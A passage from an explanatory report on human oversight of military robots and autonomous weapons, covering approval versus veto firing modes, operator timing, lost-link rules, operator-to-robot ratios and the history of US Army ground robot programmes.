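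Software can also share control with the operator by guessing what the operator wants and helping to do it. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people used a robot to shelve and sort objects. Only one person liked plain joystick control best for shelving, and only two did for sorting. Software help was just as unpopular when the robot didn't show what it had guessed. About three quarters of people preferred some kind of visual display of the guess when shelving, and about two thirds did when sorting. These figures measure what people liked, which may differ from what made them accurate.

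A robot that follows a crewed vehicle suits supply runs. The National Research Council wanted such robots to be more reliable than crewed vehicles, which makes sense because nobody is aboard to free a jammed wheel. The driver in front also becomes a kind of operator, without a control screen, and has to remember that the heavier vehicle behind will drive onto the same bridge.

Companies like to demonstrate task assignment because it looks effortless. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a demonstration of Anduril's software in which one person gave fairly simple directions to several "robotic wingmen". Anduril paid the journalists' travel costs. In Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*, the company's engineering chief for combat aircraft recalls that its Fury drone took off, flew its mission and landed after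 one push of a button.

The operator's effort comes later, when the plan breaks down. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), volunteers gave tasks to a robot swarm through a language model, which turned each task into a sequence of steps. Physiological measurements showed less stress when the steps ran without help, and more when a step failed and the volunteer had to go back to the language model. An operator in combat might have to do this after ten minutes without looking at the robot. The average workload over a mission can therefore be low even if the operator is overwhelmed at the worst moment, and this problem grows when one person supervises several machines.

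### Approval or veto

Steps 5 and 6 of the scale can look almost identical on a screen, with a box around the target, a countdown and a button. If nobody presses the button, the weapon holds fire at step 5 and fires at step 6. Under the Directive, that difference can make a weapon autonomous rather than semi-autonomous.

Suppose a weapon's software raises 100 alerts, of which 90 are real targets and 10 are false alarms. The operator always judges correctly but, because of distractions and radio trouble, answers only 80% of the alerts in time. If the weapon needs the operator's approval to fire, it fires at 72 of the 90 real targets and at none of the false alarms. If it fires unless the operator vetoes the shot, it fires at all 90 real targets and at two of the false alarms.

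For a ship's gun, the 18 missed targets might be missiles, any of which could sink the ship, and the two mistakes might be seagulls. For the scout in a village, the missed targets are fighters who got away, and the mistakes are villagers. A veto is clearly better for the ship and approval for the village, even though the operator and the software perform as well in one case as in the other.

The Cipher Brief argues for the veto in air defence. When drones attack in large numbers, requiring a person to approve every intercept can lead to more civilian and military deaths, it argues, than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. This argument is convincing where everything in the sky is hostile. Near a working airport, however, the system could shoot down an airliner. The defenders would need to know how often the software would make that mistake without intervention, because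 operators will sometimes fail to stop it.

### Twenty seconds to decide

Whichever button the designers choose, the operator needs time to use it. Suppose the scout's cameras pick up a man with what looks like a rifle, who will reach cover in 20 seconds. The radio link takes 3 seconds in total to carry the picture to the operator and the answer back. The operator needs 12 seconds to look closely at the object in the man's hands, compare the man's position with those of friendly troops and check whether anyone is standing behind him.

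20 − 3 − 12 = 5 seconds to spare

In those five seconds the operator has to do everything else, such as notice the alert while looking at another screen, or ask the platoon leader whether a patrol has moved. The last image the operator saw is also 3 seconds old by the time an approval reaches the gun, and in that time a man walking at a normal pace moves about 4 metres.

Smoke drifts across the street, and the check now takes 17 seconds, which is all the time the operator has. If it took 18, a careful approval would arrive one second too late.

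The less time the man is in view, the less of the check the operator can complete. If he is in a car and will be out of sight in 10 seconds, the operator has 7 seconds for a check that takes 12. If he will be out of sight in 5 seconds, the operator has 2, which is enough to see the software's box and press the button but not to find out whether the box is around the right person. The programme can still truthfully state in its documents that a human is in the loop.

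An operator in that position can insist on the full check and approve almost nothing, or approve almost everything and hope the software is right. Commanders will probably notice the first kind of operator sooner. An operator with a veto faces the same choice in reverse, and can either stop every shot there was no time to check, which makes the weapon useless, or allow them all.

The 12-second figure is invented, but it isn't high. Gegoff and colleagues' students took between 14 and 20 seconds on average to make a correct choice, depending on the display, and no one in their task was hiding. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone on video heard a warning sound, watched for ten more seconds and then had up to seven to choose an action or reject all the options. They had up to 17 seconds in total, the same as the scout's operator has after the radio delay.

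A programme office can time trained operators in a simulator before it chooses the radio and sets the crew size, and it can keep timing them afterwards. If a proper check takes 12 seconds but operators in the field usually approve after two, they are no longer checking properly.

### Can a better screen speed up the check?

Designers can lengthen the window with longer-range cameras, cut the delay by moving the operator closer, or try to make the check itself quicker.

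Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, studied a similar decision, in which soldiers at a checkpoint must judge whether an approaching vehicle is a suicide attack. They cite an earlier analysis of more than 1,000 reports from checkpoints in Afghanistan, which found that 204 civilians were killed or injured and no suicide car bombs were stopped.

One experiment compared three aids for deciding whether a vehicle is hostile, all of which give the same answer as each other in every case. With the shortest, the soldier works through up to three questions and stops as soon as one gives an answer. If there is more than one person in the vehicle, the soldier treats it as harmless. If the driver is alone and doesn't slow down or stop, the soldier treats it as hostile. If the driver slows down or stops, the soldier looks for other signs of a threat, such as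 an intelligence warning. The second aid requires all three questions every time, and the third is a table of risks. People learned the shortest aid faster, applied it more accurately under time pressure and remembered it better, all by wide margins.

The scout's operator could use a list like that. It would need regular revision, because an enemy who works out the first question will put a passenger in the car to change the answer.

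Many designers would rather have the software explain its recommendations. This seems a natural extension of the Directive's requirement for transparent feedback on a system's status. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in two experiments with 161 students. The task was again to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, with advice that was right 80% of the time. In some missions, the students could decide whether to see a fuller explanation.

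They asked for it in only 41% of missions, and a fifth of them never asked. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but labelling it high-risk and deducting more bonus money for a mistake made no clear difference. Having the choice didn't make them more accurate.

Pooling these two experiments with four earlier ones by the same group gave a more important result. Full explanations made people faster and better at accepting correct advice, but no better at rejecting wrong advice. They also made people more inclined to agree with the software in general. That is a worthwhile trade-off when choosing a delivery vehicle. With a gun, the operator is there mainly to catch wrong recommendations, and explanations did not measurably help people do that.

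A label with a confidence score, such as "fighter, 87%", may add little to the operator's judgement. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people received advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations helped them use it well, but confidence scores did not. A second camera angle would at least provide evidence that the software hasn't already interpreted.

All these participants were novices, and trained operators may behave differently.

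### When the link is lost

Both buttons depend on a working radio. Radios in hilly country often drop out for a few seconds, so engineers must first decide how long a silence counts as a lost link. They must then give the machine a rule for what to do when the link is lost.

A ground robot that loses contact with its operator can simply stop, although it may then block the road or be captured. An aircraft can only circle until its fuel or battery runs low. Either can return to base, but it may have to navigate without satellite signals, since an enemy may be jamming those too. Taking a direct route also shows the enemy where the base is.

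A robot that loses its link to the operator can continue its task. This is often the best choice for a scout robot with its gun locked, because it can take pictures behind a hill and send them when the link comes back. If the gun were unlocked, the same rule would have the robot select people to shoot without the operator.

The machine can also finish an attack that the operator has already approved. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. Without the link, the operator can't call off the attack if, for example, a school bus pulls up beside the target. One remedy is to let approvals expire. An approval to hit a bomber parked on an airfield could safely last several minutes, but one to shoot a man in a street should probably last a few seconds.

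If a weapon always holds fire when it loses its link to the operator, an enemy will disarm it by jamming that link with a cheap transmitter. Designers respond by moving the last human decision to an earlier point in the mission, when the radio still works. At first the machine only has to manage the final dive by itself, but as the jamming reaches further out, the machine also has to find its own way to the target area. If the operator loses contact before anyone has seen a target, the machine can either return without attacking or choose a target itself.

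Most weapons in Ukraine have not gone that far. The Cipher Brief reports that they mainly use autonomy for the final approach, for navigating through jamming and for avoiding collisions, while an operator remains in or on the loop. Russia's V2U may be an exception. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as an autonomous loitering munition, and Just Security says it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report of a test in about mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their own communications as planned, rather than because of jamming, then searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input.

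Autonomy is one of several answers to jamming. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unspool a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries clear video and cannot be jammed by radio. The fibre limits their range and can snag or break, but the operator sees the target until impact. A programme that cites jamming to justify removing the approval step should have to explain why a cable, a better radio or a relay drone would not be enough.

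### The Altius, and who sets the limits

A machine's abilities are a poor guide to how people use it. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can run a whole mission but reportedly wait for an operator to approve each attack. When the company introduced the armed versions, it described the design as autonomous and said that one operator could control several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. It also said that the Altius had already demonstrated target recognition and coordinated strikes.

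The approval step is hard to reconcile with some of the company's other statements. In Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), the founder, Palmer Luckey, describes a drone with a "brain" that can look for targets, identify them and fly into them. Soldiers can program it before launch to search for Russian tanks, and it then needs no guidance from them, which makes it hard to stop by jamming. The chief executive says in the same report that AI weapons are "not about taking humans out of the loop". But an operator can't approve an attack without being able to reach the drone, so either it needs a working link when it attacks or some missions can run without approval.

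This matters because the drone is in use. The United States has bought hundreds of Altius-600Ms for Ukraine, according to OODA Loop, and Defense Mirror (2025) reports that the US Army tested an Altius 600 against a dummy Russian howitzer in September 2025. The Directive binds American crews but not Ukrainian ones. Links are also getting longer. In April 2026 Anduril announced that an Apache helicopter had launched the larger Altius 700, which UNITED24 Media says can fly up to 160 kilometres.

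A limit on a machine can be technical, meaning the machine cannot do something, or set by policy, meaning it can but its users have orders not to let it. Just Security attributes the restraint on the Altius to both its design and standard operating procedure.

The case for technical limits is that they still work when people are frightened, exhausted or under pressure to produce results. If a gun's software has no path from finding a target to firing, the gun will not fire by itself, even when an operator has lost patience with the approval screen. Testers can check such a limit once, on the machine, instead of having to trust every unit that will use it. The limit also stays in place if the gun is sold to an army with looser rules, although that army's programmers could remove it.

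The case for policy limits is that engineers cannot foresee every battle. The same drone might hunt warships in an otherwise empty sea one week and fly over a town the next, and a commander who knows the area can set the right rule for each. Commanders can also tighten control overnight, for instance after troops discover that the software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles. If the designer has made approval compulsory, a warship's crew may be unable to respond fast enough to 30 incoming drones.

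But orders can be relaxed as quickly as they are tightened. Just Security points out that restrictive policies often rest on the remaining technical weaknesses of autonomous weapons. If so, the approval step on the Altius may last only until its users trust its target recognition, or until jamming makes approval impractical. Removing the step would not require any change to the drone.

Commanders can also set limits for each mission. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* uses "program" to mean all the instructions a system is given before the trigger moment, including the classes of target it may attack and the rules for attacking them. The article argues that responsibility should attach to choices commanders can make at human speed with adequate information. A commander could load one program for the open sea that permits attacks on warships, and another for a town that permits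 no attacks without approval. Once a drone is in the air, the program works like a technical limit even if the communications link fails. However, its effectiveness depends on the drone's ability to tell a warship from a ferry, and it cannot take account of anything that happens after launch.

A weapon such as the scout's gun should probably require operator approval by default and allow a veto mode only if a second person, outside the platoon, unlocks it for a set time. The machine should log who unlocked it and when. A platoon about to be overrun could still get the faster mode, but it would have to request it by radio, and the call may not get through.

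## How many machines can one operator supervise?

The scout's operator has five seconds to spare when there is one vehicle to supervise and one man to identify. But armies justify robots partly by promising that one person will run several. Suppose a second scout raises an alert at the same moment, about another man who will reach cover in 20 seconds. The operator spends 12 seconds on each man in turn and the radio link adds three, so the second answer arrives after 27 seconds, seven seconds too late.

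A programme office can check a promised ratio before it plans its crews around it, starting with some simple arithmetic.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines that one operator can supervise effectively. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably unattended. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to attend to it, including working out what is wrong and giving the order.

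Each robot goes through a cycle. It works alone for NT seconds, then takes up IT seconds of the operator's time. The number of robots that one operator can serve in turn is therefore the length of the cycle divided by the interaction time:

(NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of help, one operator can supervise 60/20 + 1 = 4 robots. While the operator helps one, the other three work alone. If the operator steers a robot by joystick, its neglect time is close to zero, so the operator can supervise only one.

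Neglect time depends on the terrain and on the minimum acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, so its neglect time is shorter in a denser wood. A contractor could lengthen the neglect time by making the robot drive more slowly, but the robot would then take longer to arrive. A neglect time therefore means little unless the contractor also states the terrain, the speed and the minimum standard of performance.

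Even then, four is an upper limit. It requires an operator who turns to each robot the instant it needs help and never has a free second. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT), the delay before the operator notices a machine and turns to it:

NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Ten seconds of waiting reduces the answer to 60/(20 + 10) + 1 = 3. The operator is then busy 60 seconds in every 90, or 67% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Three robots are just within that limit, while four would keep the operator busy all the time.

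A programme can also measure fan-out directly. Testers give an operator one robot, then two, then three, and note when adding another stops improving the result. Olsen and Goodrich consider this realistic but slow, because each number of robots needs several trials. A quicker method is to give the operator too many robots and count how many are working acceptably at any time. Either test can mislead if the task is too small. If there are only two targets to find, a third robot adds nothing, even if the operator could supervise it.

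### When several robots need help at once

A fixed wait of ten seconds is a simplification, because the wait grows with the number of robots. Suppose that robots need help at random and independently of one another, and that neglect times average 60 seconds and interaction times 20 seconds, both following the exponential distributions common in queueing theory. Even if the operator notices every problem immediately, a robot waits about 12 seconds on average with three robots and about 21 with four. With four, an average of only 2.4 are working unattended at any moment, compared with three in the perfect schedule.

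In combat, a single cause can affect several robots at once. A jammer can cut every radio link, and smoke can blind every camera in a street. If three robots stop together, and the operator takes 10 seconds to turn to each and 20 to help it, the third waits 70 seconds before the operator starts to help it, and an enemy missile crew could fire more than once in that time.

A requirement that one soldier operate four vehicles should state what the soldier must still be able to do when all four need help at once, because an average workload does not show such moments.

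### Experiments with several vehicles

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets. None had operated drones in service. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. There were seven such events in one 30-minute session and 13 in the other.

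The participants worked in four groups of three, each with a different display. One display showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third added recommendations for smoothing out busy periods. The fourth had software that automatically armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Problems that the participant had not noticed caused most of the waiting. This waiting averaged 264 seconds, against 35 seconds for drones queueing while the participant dealt with another one. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the participant was doing nothing else at the time, so participants missed these problems even though they had time to deal with them. Some forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger area.

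When Cummings and Mitchell included the measured waits in the formula, predicted capacity for the busier session fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The group with the veto had the smallest drop. The group with recommendations struggled most, because its members kept adjusting the schedule to follow the software's advice and lost track of the drones. Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real strike, so problems arose closer together, but participants did not experience the hours of boredom.

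Cummings and Mitchell summarise earlier simulations in which operators controlled from one to 12 aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles, with varying degrees of automation. A programme could cite these results to support almost any ratio it wanted.

More recently, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the number of machines changes during a mission, as it will when the enemy shoots some down. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, they showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their workload.

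When volunteers watched clips of drone swarms, adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to their accuracy. After a small reduction, however, they often reported a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same, as if they had not yet recovered from the larger swarm. Adding eight drones at once made them less accurate, and removing eight made them more accurate. This suggests that a commander should reinforce an operator's swarm a few drones at a time. The results don't show how many drones a trained soldier can command, because the volunteers only watched. Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit impractical because so much depends on the task and the controls.

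Giving orders adds another kind of load. Volunteers in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* found this when their plans failed. Such failures take interaction time, and a swarm in combat will have many of them.

### Crews with other work to do

Many military operators will supervise robots while doing another job. A tank gunner, for example, also has to watch for nearby enemies, and a pilot who directs drones also has to fly.

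The US Army studied this problem for Future Combat Systems, its 2000s programme to build a networked family of lighter crewed vehicles, drones and ground robots. Analysts at the Army Research Laboratory used a computer model called IMPRINT. They listed each soldier's tasks during a mission, estimated how long each task took and rated its demands on sight, hearing, thought and movement. The software simulated the mission and added up the demands wherever tasks overlapped. A person can search visually and listen at the same time fairly well, but has much more trouble doing two visual searches at once.

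The Army wanted a smaller crew for its future tank to make the tank lighter. *Using IMPRINT to Translate Human Performance into System and Mission Effectiveness* (Mitchell and Samms, 2009) describes how analysts used the IMPRINT model to compare a crew of three with three ways of dividing the work between two soldiers. If the gunner also drove, the tank could not shoot on the move. If the commander drove, the workload was higher than in any other arrangement. The best two-soldier arrangement had the commander also fire the gun, but the analysts still judged a crew of two "high risk". The Army changed the crew requirement, and the main contractor made the third crew member a gunner. The correction cost little because the tank was still a design concept.

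The analysts then had to choose a member of the tank crew to run the robots. According to *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, the gunner seemed the best choice in Mitchell's 2005 model because the gunner was overloaded less often than the commander or the driver. But in the model the gunner sometimes stopped looking for and shooting at targets in order to deal with the robot.

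Watching a robot's video and watching the surroundings are both visual searches, so Mitchell and Samms's model cut accuracy on one of them by 90%. If the gunner neglected the surroundings, the crew might miss nine out of ten targets. Two of the platoon's three tanks would have gunners in this position, and the briefing gives them a 10% chance of survival.

These figures are much weaker than they look, because the 90% is a penalty in the model, not a count of targets that soldiers missed, and the survival figure holds only if every missed enemy destroys the tank. There is better support for the direction of the effect. In a 2009 simulation by Chen and Joyner, people who did the gunner's job while using a robot to find targets performed worse and reported a higher workload than people with one task. Their gunnery got worse as the robot's task became harder.

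The laboratory also tried to check the model with soldiers. In *A Procedure for Collecting Mental Workload Data During an Experiment*, Mitchell, Abounader and colleagues (2009) put six soldiers into two simulated tank crews for eight missions, including searching for roadside bombs and following an insurgent through a town. As the model had predicted, radio messages interfered with other tasks. While looking for one position on the map, a platoon leader missed another that came over the radio and gave the platoon the wrong coordinates. The leader then missed a further message while trying to correct the mistake.

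Yet in all eight missions, that platoon leader's workload ratings ranged only from "more than enough time for all tasks" to "all tasks going well". The soldiers gave their ratings during pauses, so the worst moments may already have passed. Even so, a programme that asks operators to rate their workload should also count what they miss. The crew chiefs, who were supposed to help with the robots, sometimes reported having nothing to do, so a better division of work might have helped the platoon leader without any new automation.

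The test left much of the model unchecked. The researchers had too few ratings to compare with its workload predictions, and they often could not tell which tasks a soldier had been combining before giving a rating. The scenarios also produced unusually heavy radio traffic, because the main purpose was to collect speech.

### Does better autonomy raise the number?

Supporters of higher ratios reply that autonomy keeps improving, so robots can work alone for longer. Under the formula, increasing neglect time from 60 to 180 seconds would more than double fan-out, from 3 to 7, if interaction takes 20 seconds and waiting takes 10.

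Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. When the controls were more autonomous, they solved many more problems and drove slightly better, but the experiment had very few participants.

Much stronger support comes from OFFSET, a swarm programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied swarm commanders during OFFSET exercises at US Army urban training sites. According to Oregon State University, the commanders chose from a set of "plays", as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments rather than steering individual vehicles. The last exercise involved more than 100 vehicles. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*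 that the commanders' estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions.

Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), a team from the arms company Northrop Grumman, report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that in November 2021 one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The user sketched commands on a map, and software divided the work among the vehicles.

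Group orders explain most of the jump from a handful of machines to more than 100. If a single 20-second order serves ten robots, each robot takes up 2 seconds of the operator's time. If each can then run unattended for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and never has to wait for the operator, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can supervise, is 60/2 + 1 = 31. This works only while the ten robots can follow the same order. If each gets stuck behind a different wall, the operator has to help them one at a time.

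Longer neglect can also make each interaction longer. An operator who returns to a robot after three minutes has to work out where it is, what it has done and why it stopped. If neglect time triples to 180 seconds and interaction time triples to 60, fan-out without waiting is 180/60 + 1 = 4, the same as before. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this reorientation time separately. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts orders only in formal logic, which might work alone for a long time, but writing the order could take longer than the time saved.

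Operators who distrust a capable robot step in early, as Olsen and Goodrich point out. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes search-and-rescue trials in which operators helped by redirecting robots to cover the area better or get through difficult terrain, but also intervened when it was unnecessary or made things worse. Training might therefore let one operator supervise more robots without any change to the robots themselves.

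The reply is weakest where the operator has to judge targets, because better driving doesn't reduce the number of people in a village whom somebody must identify. If each scout raises one alert a minute and a proper check takes 12 seconds, five scouts take up all of the operator's time. With a sixth, some alerts get a shorter check or none. The OFFSET results are good evidence that one person can direct 100 vehicles around a town, but they don't show that the same person could make a careful decision about everyone those vehicles find.

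### The people outside the ratio

The user who controlled 174 vehicles worked in a team, which Taranta and colleagues divided into five roles according to how much one person could handle. A commander made the plan, and the operator turned it into orders. A health engineer monitored the network and the state of each vehicle, and could diagnose faults remotely. A field operations officer organised deployment, recovery and safety, and a support crew collected the vehicles and prepared them for the next run.

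If only one person had filled each role, there would have been about 35 vehicles per person, but the support crew was a team, so the actual ratio was lower. The operator could also ask the health engineer to investigate errors or command individual vehicles, so someone else handled some of the slow interactions that lower fan-out. The company had more than 250 vehicles, but logistics prevented it from running 250 at once in any official exercise.

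Taranta and colleagues expect less need for field support as the technology matures, and attribute some of the staffing in the experiments to safety rules and short battery life. That is reasonable, but staff will still be needed to charge the batteries.

Suppose one operator can supervise four scout robots, and the Army wants the robots available day and night.

| Work | People on duty | Shifts | Total |
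|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising the scouts | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Studying the video and other sensor data | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Maintenance and repair | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Transport, launch and recovery | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **All work** | | | **10** |

The Army needs ten people for four robots, or 2.5 per robot, although the advertised ratio is one person to four robots. During trials and training, each robot may also need a safety driver, who rides in it or follows it and can stop it in an emergency. That would bring the total to 14 people, or 3.5 per robot.

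Suppose better autonomy lets one operator supervise eight scouts instead of four. The Army still needs three operators, but twice as many scouts produce twice as much video and break down twice as often. If the other seven jobs therefore become 14, the eight scouts need 17 people. Doubling the number of scouts per operator has reduced the staff per robot by only 15%, from 2.5 to about 2.1. An army that wants to reduce staffing might do better to buy scouts that break down less often.

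The National Research Council found in 2002 that uncrewed systems needed many more technicians than crewed ones, and it saw no compelling argument that ground robots would let the Army manage with fewer soldiers. Its figures are old, but planners can still be too optimistic. In 2024, one unit testing the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle decided that it needed three control vehicles, rather than the expected two, for every two robots (Breaking Defense, 2024).

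The National Research Council saw saving soldiers' lives as the compelling reason to buy ground robots, which could take on the most dangerous missions. Robots can save lives even if each needs several people, provided those people are in less danger than the soldiers the robot replaces. An analyst can work far from the fighting, but a crew that launches short-range drones or recovers a broken-down scout robot often cannot, so any estimate of the lives a programme will save should account for the risk to that crew.

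## What happened to the US Army's ground robot programmes?

The US Army wanted ground robots largely to keep soldiers out of the most dangerous places, the reason the National Research Council gave. Since 2003 it has worked on three major programmes to develop them: Future Combat Systems, the Autonomous Navigation System and the Robotic Combat Vehicle. All three were cancelled. Immature technology, unsettled requirements and money all contributed, but their relative importance varied by programme.

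### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems entered formal development in May 2003. After a restructuring in 2004, it covered 18 systems on one information network, including eight types of crewed vehicle, four classes of drone and several ground robots.

According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), the Army's heavy forces had enough firepower but took too long to deploy, while its light forces deployed quickly but lacked firepower. The Army hoped to solve this problem by making the new vehicles light enough to fly to a war. Their crews would use the network to find the enemy and shoot first, rather than rely on thick armour to withstand a hit.

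By 2009 the Army was planning a small ground robot, an armed one and two versions of a larger vehicle called the MULE, one to carry equipment and one to deal with mines, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009). Soldiers would be able to drive robots remotely or have them follow a road, another vehicle or a person on foot.

The Army had a good argument for designing all this together. Armies usually buy the best tank, radio and drone they can get, then struggle to connect them. That approach causes more problems for robots than for most machines, because a robot's operator depends on the radio link and control screen, and both are expensive to change late. GAO criticised the programme year after year but still called the concept impressive.

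But a shared design meant that delay in one part could hold up the rest. To work as intended, FCS needed 52 other programmes that the Army was running separately. If each had a 98% chance of delivering on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 52 would do so would be about 35% (0.98⁵²).

One of the 52 was the Joint Tactical Radio System, a new family of military radios. In 2006 GAO warned that the success of FCS could depend on this programme, which the Pentagon was already restructuring because of serious development problems. Without a dependable radio, a soldier could not drive a robot remotely or see through its cameras. In 2009 the network's performance was still largely unproven, and Congress had ordered a separate study of how well it would withstand jamming, enemy attack and bad weather.

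The other technologies were also immature. None of the 49 the programme considered critical had reached the level of maturity that Pentagon policy recommended for the start of development. By 2008, only two of 44 had reached the level they should have had five years earlier, according to Government Executive's *GAO*, an article on that year's audit. Those two were a precision artillery round and a tool for assessing casualties, both begun long before FCS. In 2009 GAO counted only four technologies below a "minimally acceptable" level. The two audits seem to have used different standards, so the counts don't show that dozens of technologies matured within a year.

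The Army also started development before it knew exactly what it wanted. By 2006 it had agreed on about 11,500 requirements for how the systems should work together, but still had to define about 90,000 more for the individual systems. It expected to relax some requirements if they proved too difficult or expensive. This was sensible in principle, but contractors were meanwhile designing vehicles to requirements that might change.

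The Army required light vehicles, but combat experience in Iraq showed that a 24-ton vehicle would not survive large mine blasts. A network that could spot distant tanks was little help against mines buried under the road. The Army raised the weight target to 28 tons, and GAO doubted that the designers could meet even that.

The cost estimates rose early and then stayed almost level:

| Year of estimate | Estimated cost | Systems in the plan |
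|---|---|---|
| 2003 | About $91 billion | 14 |
| 2005 | $108 billion | 18 |
| 2006 | $160.7 billion | 18 |
| 2008 | $160 billion | 14 |
| 2009 | $159 billion | 14 |

The 2005 figure is from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), and the 2003 figure follows from GAO's statement a year later that costs had risen by 76% since the programme began. GAO attributed the rise partly to the restructuring, which added systems and four years of work, and partly to managers learning what the requirements involved. The later figures are more worrying than they look, because the Army had dropped four systems without making the programme noticeably cheaper. In 2006 the Army planned to equip 15 brigades at an average of $10.7 billion each, including development. The other programmes that FCS depended on would have brought the total to around $200 billion.

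Army leaders replied that they had deliberately started early to change the Army's culture, and that the risks were manageable. Their confidence that the new force would be at least as good as the old one rested mostly on computer simulations. In 2009 GAO found that the Army had spent about 60% of its development money, but the most expensive work before the production decision was still to come. Congress would also have to start paying for production before most prototypes arrived.

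GAO added that the gaps in knowledge were not necessarily avoidable, since they reflected how immature the programme was. This seems fair to the engineers, who were trying to do in one programme what might have taken several, but it is less favourable to the officials who had approved development in 2003.

The Pentagon began cancelling the vehicles later in 2009. By then the Army had added a third soldier to the future tank's crew based on its workload models, but no crew ever used that tank in combat while overseeing a robot.

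### The Autonomous Navigation System

The robots' driving system, the Autonomous Navigation System (ANS), outlasted FCS by two years. General Dynamics Robotic Systems was developing this set of sensors, processors and software for as many as 13 types of crewed and uncrewed vehicle. After FCS ended, the Army planned to fit ANS to a new robot, the Multi-Mission Unmanned Ground Vehicle, which would carry different equipment for jobs such as countering roadside bombs. The Army cancelled both ANS and the new robot in 2011.

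GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) found that about 90% of the hardware and 75% of the software were complete. The designers had passed their critical design review and released the technical drawings. The percentages make the system look closer to completion than it was, because the remaining quarter of the software included the hardest parts.

The company was writing the software in three phases, each adding more autonomy. It had finished the first and most of the second, but had only begun the third. The unfinished work included driving at higher speeds and safely following a soldier. Both are difficult because the vehicle has little time to react. To have the same time to respond, a robot travelling at 10 metres a second needs to recognise a ditch from twice as far away as one travelling at 5, and it also needs more room to stop. A soldier on foot may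 fall or turn back just in front of a vehicle that weighs several tons.

Engineers had demonstrated the system on nine vehicles, but not on FCS vehicles, which were not available. It could avoid obstacles and follow a route or a lead vehicle over varied ground, but only at moderate speeds, below what the Army required. It had not undergone independent operational testing, which normally takes place close to production.

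To decide whether to keep funding ANS, the Army brought in a group of robotics experts, the Red Team. They had ten days to compare ANS with six other military and commercial systems, including two Marine Corps robots and Google's driverless car. They considered how each system sensed its surroundings, how intelligently it behaved, what terrain it could handle, how mature it was and what it cost.

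The experts found that ANS offered nothing unique in basic navigation. Two of the other systems could already follow a soldier on foot, a function the ANS engineers had not yet made safe. But the commercial systems had driven almost entirely on paved roads, while ANS had worked off-road. ANS had also had more demonstrations than the others, and its designers had hardened it for combat.

The Red Team had no time to run field trials and did not use test data or reports. Its members knew the systems well and had watched many demonstrations, so their judgement had some value. They could list the functions each system had demonstrated, but such a list doesn't show how often each one fails. Two robots may both avoid obstacles, while one needs rescuing every kilometre and the other every 100 kilometres. That difference largely determines how many robots one soldier can supervise.

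The comparison was also unfair to ANS because the Army had told the company to keep working to the original FCS requirements even after cancelling FCS. These included driving backwards as fast as forwards, which takes extra sensors, and protecting the electronics against shock and electromagnetic interference. This protection was the biggest reason for the system's cost, yet some of the requirements fell outside the five criteria the Red Team used to judge it. At an estimated $250,000 each in production, ANS was still cheaper than the two Marine Corps robots, at more than $300,000, but more expensive than Google's system, at $150,000. Most of the other estimates were based on prototypes and could easily have changed.

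The stronger argument for cancelling ANS was that it had no validated requirement. The Army had tried to get one for the Multi-Mission vehicle and failed because its users' priorities kept changing. A broader document on the need for uncrewed systems had to come first, but it had been in preparation since November 2009 and was still unfinished in August 2012. Commanders in the field had sent urgent requests for a robot to deal with roadside bombs, but officials ranked these below other needs, partly because the sensors for finding the bombs were not ready.

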